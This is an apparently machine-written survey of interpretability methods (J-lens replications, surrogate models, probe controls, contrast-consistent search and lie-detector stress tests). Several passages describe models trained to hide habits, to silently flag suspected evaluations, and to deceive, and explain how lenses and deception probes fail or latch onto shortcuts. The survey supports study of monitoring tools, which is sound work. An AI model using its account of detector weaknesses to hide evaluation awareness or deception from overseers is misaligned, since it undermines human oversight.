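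avalur attributes the failure to model size and to a more sophisticated method in the original, a "gradient-pursuit reconstruction over a learned overcomplete dictionary". The second reason is a misunderstanding. Gurnee and colleagues used gradient pursuit to split concept vectors into parts, not for this ablation. Their ablation did leave out any token among the model's own ten most likely next words, so that it wouldn't simply block the answer, and avalur's account mentions no such exception. Model size remains a possible explanation, but testing it would take the same ablation on a much larger open model.

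### Different architectures

Two models that both have a workspace may still produce lens readings on different scales. The Hugging Face user solarkyle, whose upload is one of several named *jspace-lenses*, fitted lenses for four Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, and published records of each model's lens readings on 500 trivia questions and whether its answers were right.

solarkyle trained a classifier on the records from the smallest Gemma to predict wrong answers from the lens readings. It also worked on the other Gemma models without retraining, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. To get this result, solarkyle rescaled each feature separately for each model by subtracting the model's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

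The rescaling matters because the same raw value can be high for one model and low for another. If a feature averages 6 in one model with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 is two standard deviations above average. In a model where the feature averages 9 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 8 is half a standard deviation below average. A threshold taken from one model's raw values can therefore fail on another, even if both models represent uncertainty in the same way.

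The transfer succeeded on three targets, but all are Gemma models and one is a modified copy of another, so it is weaker evidence of a shared structure than success on three unrelated models would be. solarkyle reports no transfer result for Qwen, so the records don't show whether the pattern extends beyond the Gemma family.

In other architectures, some information may be stored where the standard lens doesn't read. Mamba models replace attention with a recurrent state, a memory that the model updates at each token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compared a J-lens on the residual stream alone with one that also reads this state. For every Mamba model tested, the combined lens did better in at least five of six families of tests. A replicator who used only the residual-stream lens could have concluded that Mamba models lack concepts that are stored in the recurrent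 state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* similarly treats a lens's failure to carry information between layers as possible evidence about the architecture.

### Using an open model to explain a closed one

*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, measured how much results on open models can reveal about closed ones, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about a passage and compared how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the answer shifted, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence.

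They scored agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight line can predict from another's. The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers, but 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. For comparison, shuffled effects gave 0.175 in the sentence test, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.91. Two models that agree on the answer therefore often rely on different parts of the text.

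Some of the agreement on answers comes from the questions having only two possible answers. Suppose that two models score +3 on average when the right answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2. If the two answers are equally common, the correlation is

9 / (9 + 4) ≈ 0.69

and r² is about 0.48, even though the models agree on nothing except which answer is right. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer was "yes", agreement on the answers fell to 0.50, close to the 0.43 for the effects of deletions. On questions that both models answered correctly, the deletions even showed more agreement than the answers. So the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 partly reflects how the researchers pooled the questions, but 0.45 is still far from perfect agreement.

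This gap can remain even when models have similar internals. The models' average attention patterns had a median r² of 0.90, but attention in one model predicted almost nothing about the effects of deletions in another (0.002). Two models can share a visible structure and still compute their answers differently, which is a reason for caution about Qwen's layer bands.

An open model can be a good stand-in for a closed one on some prompts. One study used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a prompt most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Selecting the prompts where Qwen was most confident in its answer did not improve accuracy.

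The study had to leave out Claude because Anthropic's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so nobody outside the company can use this method to measure how well Qwen substitutes for Claude. The deletions also change the input rather than the activations, so the results don't directly show whether a J-lens finding would transfer from one model to another.

### How the test model was trained

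Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behavior. Because the researchers know what the behavior is, they can check whether a tool finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the results of such tests depend on how the behavior was trained into the model.

The researchers trained 61 models to each show one of three harmless habits: stating falsehoods about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including example conversations, documents that mention the behavior, and pairs of better and worse answers. One method mixed these pairs into the original training data of OLMo, an open model, to imitate how a habit might arise naturally. They adjusted the training so that models with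 the same habit showed it about equally often.

How easily the tools found a habit varied greatly with the training method. The integrated method usually made the habit harder to find than methods that added it afterwards, but the ranking of the methods changed with the habit, the interpretability tool and sometimes the base model. Regenerating the training data for the submarine habit also made that habit harder to find. The order of the training examples mattered little, although the researchers checked this for only one habit.

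Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, training a clean model from the other family on the answers of a model that already had the habit. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models but in only 16.3% for their distilled students. For students whose teacher had learned from pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%.

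The logit lens and the J-lens showed similar trends in the distilled models the researchers tested. The scores partly have to agree because the researchers took each lens's best score from three layers, and the lenses are identical at the last of the three. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of training than about which lens to choose.

Nanda suggests that common model organisms may be too easy partly because training on a narrow topic can make a model represent that topic all the time. A lens may then find the topic even in unrelated text. The J++-lens's advantage over the J-lens may likewise not hold for backdoors planted in other ways. Testing this would take backdoors planted by several training methods, not just more backdoors planted by the same one. The base models used by Szablewski and colleagues have only about one billion parameters, so the effect of the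 training method could be larger or smaller in a model the size of Qwen 3.6 27B.

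## When the replication scores something the original did not claim

In September 2026, the person who wrote the GPT-2 reimplementation concluded in a post that the J-lens "does not work" on GPT-2 small or medium. The logit lens had done better at every layer of the smaller model and nearly every layer of the larger one. The code had passed its exact checks, so a wrong derivative probably didn't cause this result. But the main score measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token, and the J-lens also does worse than the logit lens on that score on Claude.

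### The test on GPT-2

The replicator fitted a J-lens for GPT-2 small on 30 text sequences and tested it on 60 other prompts. For each prompt, the replicator took the model's most likely next token and recorded its rank under each lens at each layer.

The comparison covers 11 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, presumably all but the last, where the two lenses are identical. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers and fell to between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

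The replicator then refitted the lens on 150 sequences. This should have reduced the sampling noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but the J-lens still lost everywhere. Its median rank was 11,184 in the first layer, 3,596 in the fourth and 405 in the ninth. So a shortage of fitting text probably isn't the main cause.

On GPT-2 medium, the post reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens at 1 of 23 layers. But at that layer it lists a median rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, and a lower rank is better. Either the replicator swapped the two figures or the J-lens lost at that layer too.

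The engineer who measured the fitting noise on GPT-2 medium also found that the J-lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens. Two people got this result independently, so it is probably real.

### Why the next token is a poor target

The replicator describes the experiment as a direct test of the claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-lens corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues did not design the J-lens to predict the output better, although it is natural to expect that of a corrected lens.

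In one of their examples, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the J-lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers and switched to the actual next token, "edly", only in the last few. "Orange" is a good reading of what the model had been told to think about, but a next-token score counts it as an error at each of those layers.

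A concept can also be active in a model long before the model uses it. When Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on a user's message, the word became available to the model, but the model did not say it until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought it had detected.

A failed test counts much against a claim only if the test would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. Suppose a J-lens that works as described has a 90% chance of losing this comparison, and a useless one has a 99% chance. A loss then multiplies the odds that the lens is useless by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the lens was useless would now think there was about a 52% chance. The 90% and 99% are invented, but the result on Claude suggests that a working lens's chance of losing can't be very low.

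The size of the loss could be more informative than the number of layers. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a randomly ordered list would give a median rank of about 25,000, and 11,184 isn't much better. But the J-lens is also mostly noise in the first third of Claude. Gurnee and colleagues measured next-token agreement by KL divergence, accuracy and entropy instead of median rank, so it is unclear whether the J-lens does worse on GPT-2 than it would on Claude by the same measure.

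### Tokens one to five places ahead

The replicator's other score is fairer because it includes later tokens, as the J-lens does. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the replicator compared how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. The J-lens was worse at all five distances, by 8 to 9 nats. A difference of 8 nats means its probability for these tokens was about 3,000 times lower, on a geometric average.

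On GPT-2 medium, the difference was 4.97 nats for the next token and 6.75, 7.24, 7.18 and 7.28 for the four after it. If the J-lens had an advantage on later tokens, the difference should have shrunk with distance, but it grew between the first token and the second and then stayed about the same. This is much better evidence against the J-lens on GPT-2 than the next-token ranks are.

The replicator also writes that the gap between the J-lens and the logit lens widened with model size, but in these figures it was narrower on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small at every distance. Two models are too few to show a trend in either direction.

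Even this fairer test covers only a small part of what the J-lens averages over. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and only 630, or 7.6%, affect the prediction of the next five tokens. Nearby positions usually have stronger effects, so their share of the average effect is larger than 7.6%, but the lens is still not designed for this range. Many of the next five tokens are also words such as "of" and "the", or details the model hasn't computed yet. A lens could correctly show "spider" in a passage that never uses the word.

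Probability scores also heavily penalize a lens for confident wrong predictions. Giving all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability produces a loss of ln(50,257), or 10.8 nats per token. The J-lens's loss was 8.8 nats higher than the logit lens's, so it could beat this uniform guess only if the logit lens's loss was below 2 nats. The logit lens would then typically have to give the right token a probability above 13%, which is hardly possible for a word five places ahead. The J-lens therefore probably did worse than a uniform guess, which a lens can do only by giving most of the probability to wrong tokens.

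Dividing a lens's scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax makes the lens less confident without changing its ranking of tokens. The replicator could have chosen the best constant for each lens on separate text and compared the lenses again. If most of the gap had disappeared, the J-lens would have been badly calibrated but not necessarily uninformative. But overconfidence can't explain the next-token result, because that result is based on ranks, which don't depend on confidence.

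### What the GPT-2 result refutes

The post is good evidence that the J-lens does not predict the next token better than the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. It also makes it unlikely that the J-lens, used without recalibration, predicts the next few words well in these models. The logit lens is a better choice for such predictions.

The headline conclusion that the J-lens doesn't work is much broader than the replicator's tests support. None of them had a known intermediate concept, and none changed an activation to see whether the answer changed accordingly, so they don't show whether the J-lens can find "spider" in GPT-2 or whether swapping it for "ant" would change the answer. They show even less about Claude, since the larger of the two models tested has only 355 million parameters. The replicator also acknowledges that the logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2.

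Testing the original claim would have taken little extra computing, because the lens already existed. The replicator could have run Anthropic's published prompts, kept those that GPT-2 can handle, and recorded where the intermediate concept appeared. GPT-2 small would fail many two-step questions, but it may be able to recognize misspelled words.

Gurnee and colleagues do claim a link between the J-lens and the output in one situation. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and they read the lens just before the model named the item. Across 14 categories, they compared the order of ten candidate answers in the J-lens and in the model's output. The two orders were usually highly correlated, and more so in later layers. A similar test on GPT-2 could use the prompt "My favorite sport is" and compare the ranks of ten sports. It would ignore commas and other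 common tokens, which can distort a comparison across the whole vocabulary.

### Good ranks for common tokens

GPT-2's final normalization adds the same vector to every activation, and the unembedding turns that vector into a fixed bonus for each token. Common tokens tend to get a larger bonus. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, the replicator found a correlation of 0.656 between the bonus and the logarithm of a token's frequency, close to another person's earlier estimate of 0.67. Both lenses end with these two steps, so both include the bonus.

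The model's most likely next token is often a common one. Suppose ten common tokens make up half of the model's top predictions in the test. A fixed list that puts those ten first would give the top prediction a median rank of 10 or better at every layer, even though the list contains no information about any prompt.

The replicator subtracted the bonus from both lenses to check whether it explained the logit lens's win. At layer 0, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910, so its good score there came mostly from the bonus. The J-lens's went from 2,759 to 40,992, which is much worse than a random order. The J-lens still lost at all 11 layers, so the bonus doesn't explain why the logit lens won. But the win at layer 0 is little evidence of how well the logit lens reads the activation, because its rank there was 910 and the J-lens did worse than chance.

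The same problem affects attempts to improve a lens. Skipping the first 32 positions of each fitting text greatly improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers. The ranks alone can't show whether the lens became better at reading activations or just ranked common tokens higher.

### A sparse lens that seemed to win

The replicator also kept only the largest 1% of entries in each J_ℓ and set the rest to zero, hoping to find a cleaner structure. This raised the number of layers where the J-lens beat the logit lens from 0 to 7 of 11.

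The lists showed that something was wrong, because the top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts. The replicator traced the surviving entries to two of the three dimensions in which GPT-2 has extremely large activations.

A simplified example shows how this can produce almost the same list every time. Suppose that the first number in the activation is about 100 on every prompt and the others are around 1. If the only entries of J left are those that multiply the first number, then

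Jh = 100 × (first column of J)

The final normalization removes the factor of 100, so every prompt produces the same vector and therefore the same list. If that list puts common tokens first, it will score well. Large entries in J are not necessarily the informative ones, as the replicator also concluded.

Inspecting the lists was enough to catch this artefact, but a control would catch less obvious cases. A researcher can score each list against the correct token for a different prompt. A fixed list scores equally well on average with these mismatched tokens, while a lens that reads the activation should score much worse. With 60 prompts there are 60 × 59 = 3,540 mismatched pairs, which can be scored without running the model again. The difference between the matched and mismatched scores is a better measure of how well the lens reads the activation than the matched score alone.

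### Repairing the lens with the identity matrix

The engineer who studied GPT-2 medium tried to fix the J-lens's poor next-token predictions. An analysis of the matrix suggested that J amplifies a few directions about ten times as strongly as the residual stream itself carries information forward. According to the engineer, this gives too much weight to grammar and punctuation and too little to content. The proposed fix adds a multiple of the identity matrix:

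(J + λI)h = Jh + λh

Suppose an activation has 1 unit along an amplified grammar direction and 5 units along a content direction that J leaves unchanged. The J-lens turns these into 10 and 5, so grammar is stronger. With λ = 2, the values are 12 and 15, so content is stronger.

The next-token score improved steadily at all layers as λ increased. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. The engineer concluded that the fault lies in the weighting, not in a lack of information, and that people who use the J-lens for monitoring need to correct the weighting. The engineer also cautioned that other models may not have this problem.

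However, most of the improvement was bound to happen. The added term, λh, is what the logit lens decodes. When λ is very large, λh outweighs Jh and the normalization removes the factor λ, so the corrected J-lens becomes the logit lens. The logit lens already had the better next-token score, so a large enough λ had to raise the J-lens's score, whether or not J contained anything useful.

Only the lead of 0.019 at layer 12 suggests that the combination is better than the logit lens alone. Since the score has to return to 0.275 as λ grows, it must peak somewhere in between. Choosing the peak on the same text used for the comparison would make it look higher than it is. Some of the engineer's quality measurements also used only 32 samples. If 0.294 were a success rate on 32 independent samples, its standard error would be about 0.08, or four times the lead.

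Even a reliable lead would only show that the combination predicts the next token better. It might be worse at finding intermediate concepts, because λh also adds back whatever the logit lens shows. In the layers of Sonnet 4.5 where the J-lens showed "color" and the logit lens showed fragments such as "vah", a large λ would replace the concept with the fragments. To find out whether the change repairs the lens, a researcher would have to score J, J + λI and the logit lens on intermediate concepts. The change would be a repair if, among the concepts that the logit lens misses, the combination found more than the plain J-lens. If the combination found only what the logit lens finds, fitting J would have been unnecessary.

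The right λ also depends on whether the program sums or averages over later positions. On prompts of 128 positions, a λ chosen for Anthropic's code would have 64.5 times as much influence in a program that averages, which could turn the J-lens into the logit lens without anyone noticing.

### One lens, two word lists

Researchers who use a lens as a detector have to decide which words count as a detection. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-lens can detect when a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol's presence or absence labels each response. The lens came from the model before this training, so it contained no information about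 the symbol's new meaning.

Donnelly and colleagues scored each word list by the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gave to its words. They averaged this score over the layers that correspond to the workspace range on Claude. The table gives the AUC for predicting the symbol from the last token before the model starts to reason. The two-word list, "fictional" and "simulation", recreates one that Anthropic used. For the longer list, which includes words such as "test", "exam" and "benchmark", they subtracted the score for words about ordinary use, such as "customer" and "production".

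| Prompts | Two-word list | Longer list minus ordinary-use words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns use the same lens, activations and labels. A researcher with only the two-word list would conclude that the J-lens is useless for this purpose, but the longer list suggests that the lens contains some of the information.

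The two-word list may describe a different kind of recognition from the Qwen model's. "Fictional" was among the words the J-lens showed when Claude read a staged story that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. The Qwen model mostly reacts to exam-like questions. It printed the symbol on 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark, but on only 0.2% of prompts from staged workplace scenarios similar to the blackmail story. A model can recognize an exam question without considering anything fictional, so the AUC of 0.531 is weak evidence against Anthropic's use of the lens.

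The AUC of 0.717 is probably too high, because it is the best of 22 ways of combining word lists, chosen on the same four benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues tested 12 neutral directions as probes at the same token position, and the 95th percentile of their AUCs was 0.692. If each of 22 independent readouts had a 5% chance of reaching 0.692 by luck, at least one would do so 68% of the time. The 22 readouts overlap and the neutral probes used a different procedure, so the 68% is only a rough guide. The result for BBH is also hard to interpret, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

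Adding common words to the list can hide changes in rarer ones. Suppose "test" stays at a probability of 0.01 while "benchmark" rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001. On its own, "benchmark" would raise the logarithmic score by 2.3. With "test" in the list, the summed probability rises only from 0.01001 to 0.0101, which raises the score by 0.009. Averaging the logarithms of the individual words would give each word the same influence, but very unlikely words could then add noise.

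Choosing the words on one set of prompts and testing them on another avoids the selection problem. One user did this in a small experiment with a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B, trying to detect when the model silently followed a misleading hint in a question. The user chose the words using two phrasings of the hint and tested them on 282 examples with three other phrasings. The AUC was 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.802). A simple classifier based on the words in the prompts reached 0.690, and the lens did not beat it by the margin the user had set in advance.

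## Cheaper probes and their controls

Researchers who have labelled examples can train a probe to detect a property directly, without choosing words for a lens. Probes take little compute and often score well, so many studies use them to look for lies or for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. But a probe can learn any difference that separates the two groups of examples, which may not be the labelled property.

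### Decoding a property and using it

A probe can decode information that the model never uses. For example, if a model stored the length of its prompt along a direction that no later layer used, a probe could recover the length perfectly, but removing the direction would not change the output.

A direction can also fail as a probe but still steer a model. Donnelly and colleagues tested another direction, TH-16, on their Qwen model that prints § when it recognizes an evaluation. TH-16 is the difference between average activations on evaluation prompts and on deployment prompts. As a probe for the symbol on the Triggers benchmark, it had an AUC of 0.443, no better than guessing. But steering with it towards evaluation raised the share of responses with the symbol from 4.8% to 45.7%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026)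 found a mismatch between detection and control for deception too. Measuring a probe's accuracy is therefore no substitute for testing an intervention.

### Three kinds of probe

The simplest probe is the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

It scores an activation h by w·h and compares the score with a threshold, often the one halfway between the classes. Logistic regression also uses a single direction, but finds it by training:

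p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here p is the probability of class 1, and training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probabilities. A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers before the output, so it can also learn combinations, such as "one of these two features but not both".

The table compares rough computing requirements for 2,000 texts of 100 tokens each, a model with seven billion parameters and a width of 4,096, and 100 rounds of training.

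| Step | Numbers to learn | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the activations | – | 2,800 trillion |
| Difference of means | 4,096 | 8 million |
| Logistic regression | 4,097 | 3 billion |
| Multilayer probe, 1,000 hidden units | 4.1 million | 3 trillion |

Even the multilayer probe adds only about a thousandth to the compute needed to run the model, so choosing a simpler probe saves almost nothing. Using fewer examples saves more compute and requires fewer labels. Researchers can also examine fewer layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examined only every fifth layer of its 70-billion-parameter model to save compute and storage.

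Two probes can be equally accurate and still find different directions. Suppose two true statements have the activations (1, 0) and (1, 2), and two false ones have (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). It gives the true statements scores of 2 and 6 and the false ones −2 and −6, so a threshold of zero classifies all four correctly.

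Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights moves towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1, 0). It also classifies all four statements correctly, but the cosine between the two directions is only 0.71. On a new true statement at (1, −2), the difference of means gives a score of −2 and wrongly labels it false, while logistic regression still labels it true.

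The better direction depends on what the second number represents. If it is sentence length, and the true statements happened to be longer, the logistic regression direction is better because it excludes length. If the model uses both numbers to represent truth, the difference of means is better for an intervention, because moving an activation along (1, 0) would leave half of the representation unchanged.

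With few examples, logistic regression can fit even random labels. A flat boundary can perfectly separate 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each under practically any labelling. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe works, and it has to be tested on new examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well on new examples by memorizing words it saw in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with probes trained to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used it at every occurrence, so "the" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on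 the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Using the 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, left selectivity at 4.1. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the roughly 40,000 sentences worked better, because memorizing random tags takes more examples than learning the real pattern. A smaller training set can therefore make a result easier to interpret while also reducing computation. But less data greatly reduced accuracy when the task was to predict which word another depends on grammatically.

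Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. This method reached 74.48% on the random tags, which made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. Any probe can easily learn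 random tags if the model represents each word clearly. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, a probe predicts each new batch of labels after training on the earlier ones. A label takes 1 bit to send if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.04 bits if the probe gave it 0.97. If two probes both reach 97% accuracy, one after 100 examples and the other after 10,000, the first has a much lower total. This makes the measure useful to researchers who want to know how few labels they need.

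Lie detectors need a different control because whole statements rarely repeat. If every statement gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements, so the control score will be close to chance however powerful the probe is. This control can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but to reveal a shortcut, a control has to preserve the structure that the probe might use.

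*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use information besides position.

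### Untrained models and shifted data

Another baseline is to train the same probe on a model with random weights. This model has learned nothing about grammar, but its residual stream still carries a distinct vector for each token, so the probe can learn which words are usually nouns. If the probe reaches 97% on the trained model and 90% on the untrained one, the model's training accounts for only 7 percentage points of the accuracy.

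A baseline needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with. Donnelly and colleagues also tested an activation oracle built on the same base model. The best of its 18 versions had a median AUC of 0.632, and the same version reached only 0.362 with the oracle training switched off. But the best of the 18 versions with the training switched off reached 0.580, which reduces the apparent gain from 0.270 to 0.052.

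Neither baseline shows whether a probe detects the target property or another one that usually accompanies it. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but a supposed truth probe could be highly selective even if it detects obedience to instructions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. Only the system prompt differs between the two conditions, so a probe could learn any difference in style that the prompts cause. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because the test examples have the same difference. Researchers need shifted data, in which the target property no longer occurs with the feature that usually accompanies it.

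### Contrast-consistent search

For some questions, nobody has reliable labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find out what a model "knows" without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From each activation, they subtracted the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe couldn't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gave the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text were true. Training minimized the average of

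(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using up to 1,000 examples from each. The averages below leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets.

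| Method | Needs labels for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that each answer is equally common | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Top principal component | No | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the UnifiedQA model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, not the wrong answers.

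The loss doesn't determine which side is "true", because swapping all the probabilities leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better score. On 400 balanced test questions, keeping the better score raises the expected accuracy of pure guessing from 50% to about 52%, so it can explain only a small part of the result.

The most important result in the table turned out to be the third row, which uses the top principal component, the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Finding this direction doesn't involve consistency. Burns and colleagues took its good score as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside models. Emmons (2023) used the same figures to argue that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and the consistency loss adds little. He calculated that the simpler method is 97 to 98% as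 effective as CCS, but that percentage is inflated because guessing alone gets 50%. Above that baseline, the simpler method achieves 20.1 of CCS's 21.2 points, or 95%. Measured from the model's own answers, it still achieves most of CCS's gain, 2.9 of 4.0 points, or 73%.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that consistency can't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that has the property, and the reverse to every other question. Its loss would be exactly zero, even though it ignores the answers.

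The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with three models, including Chinchilla 70B, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they asked whether movie reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, principal components and a clustering method fell to about 50%. Principal components and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly from many starting points but not from others.

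A more realistic version added a character's opinion of the review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the right answer. The other methods had picked out a more prominent feature.

Each text ended with a statement such as "I think it is positive", so the probes may have detected whether the sentiment word there matched the one in Alice's sentence, rather than her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, while the other unsupervised methods stayed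 accurate.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that it finds truth. These findings are compatible with the accuracy Burns and colleagues measured, and Farquhar and colleagues got similarly good results with ordinary prompts. But that accuracy no longer supports the explanation that CCS works by exploiting the logical structure of knowledge.

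*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses distracting features. CCS removes the largest difference between the paired texts, their endings, but the next largest may not be knowledge either. Subtracting separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts would remove the distraction those words create. This is harder for a character's beliefs, which may not divide the prompts into obvious groups. Farquhar and colleagues expected future unsupervised methods to still have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

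### Lie detectors and role-play

Probes trained with labels have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight published linear probes for truth, lies or deception and tested them on role-play. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered about 1,500 questions twice, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

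The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. If "lying" instead means contradicting the character's own view, a probe that tracks the flat-earther character's beliefs could be working correctly. The researchers chose their definition because users see the same false content whether or not the character believes it.

The table gives the AUC on Llama for ranking true answers above false ones. In the "own prompt" test, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting only which prompt was used. The "same prompt" test puts both answers after the character prompt. In the formatting test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the model has to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices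 are "(13)" and "[11]".

| Training data | Own prompt | Same prompt | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
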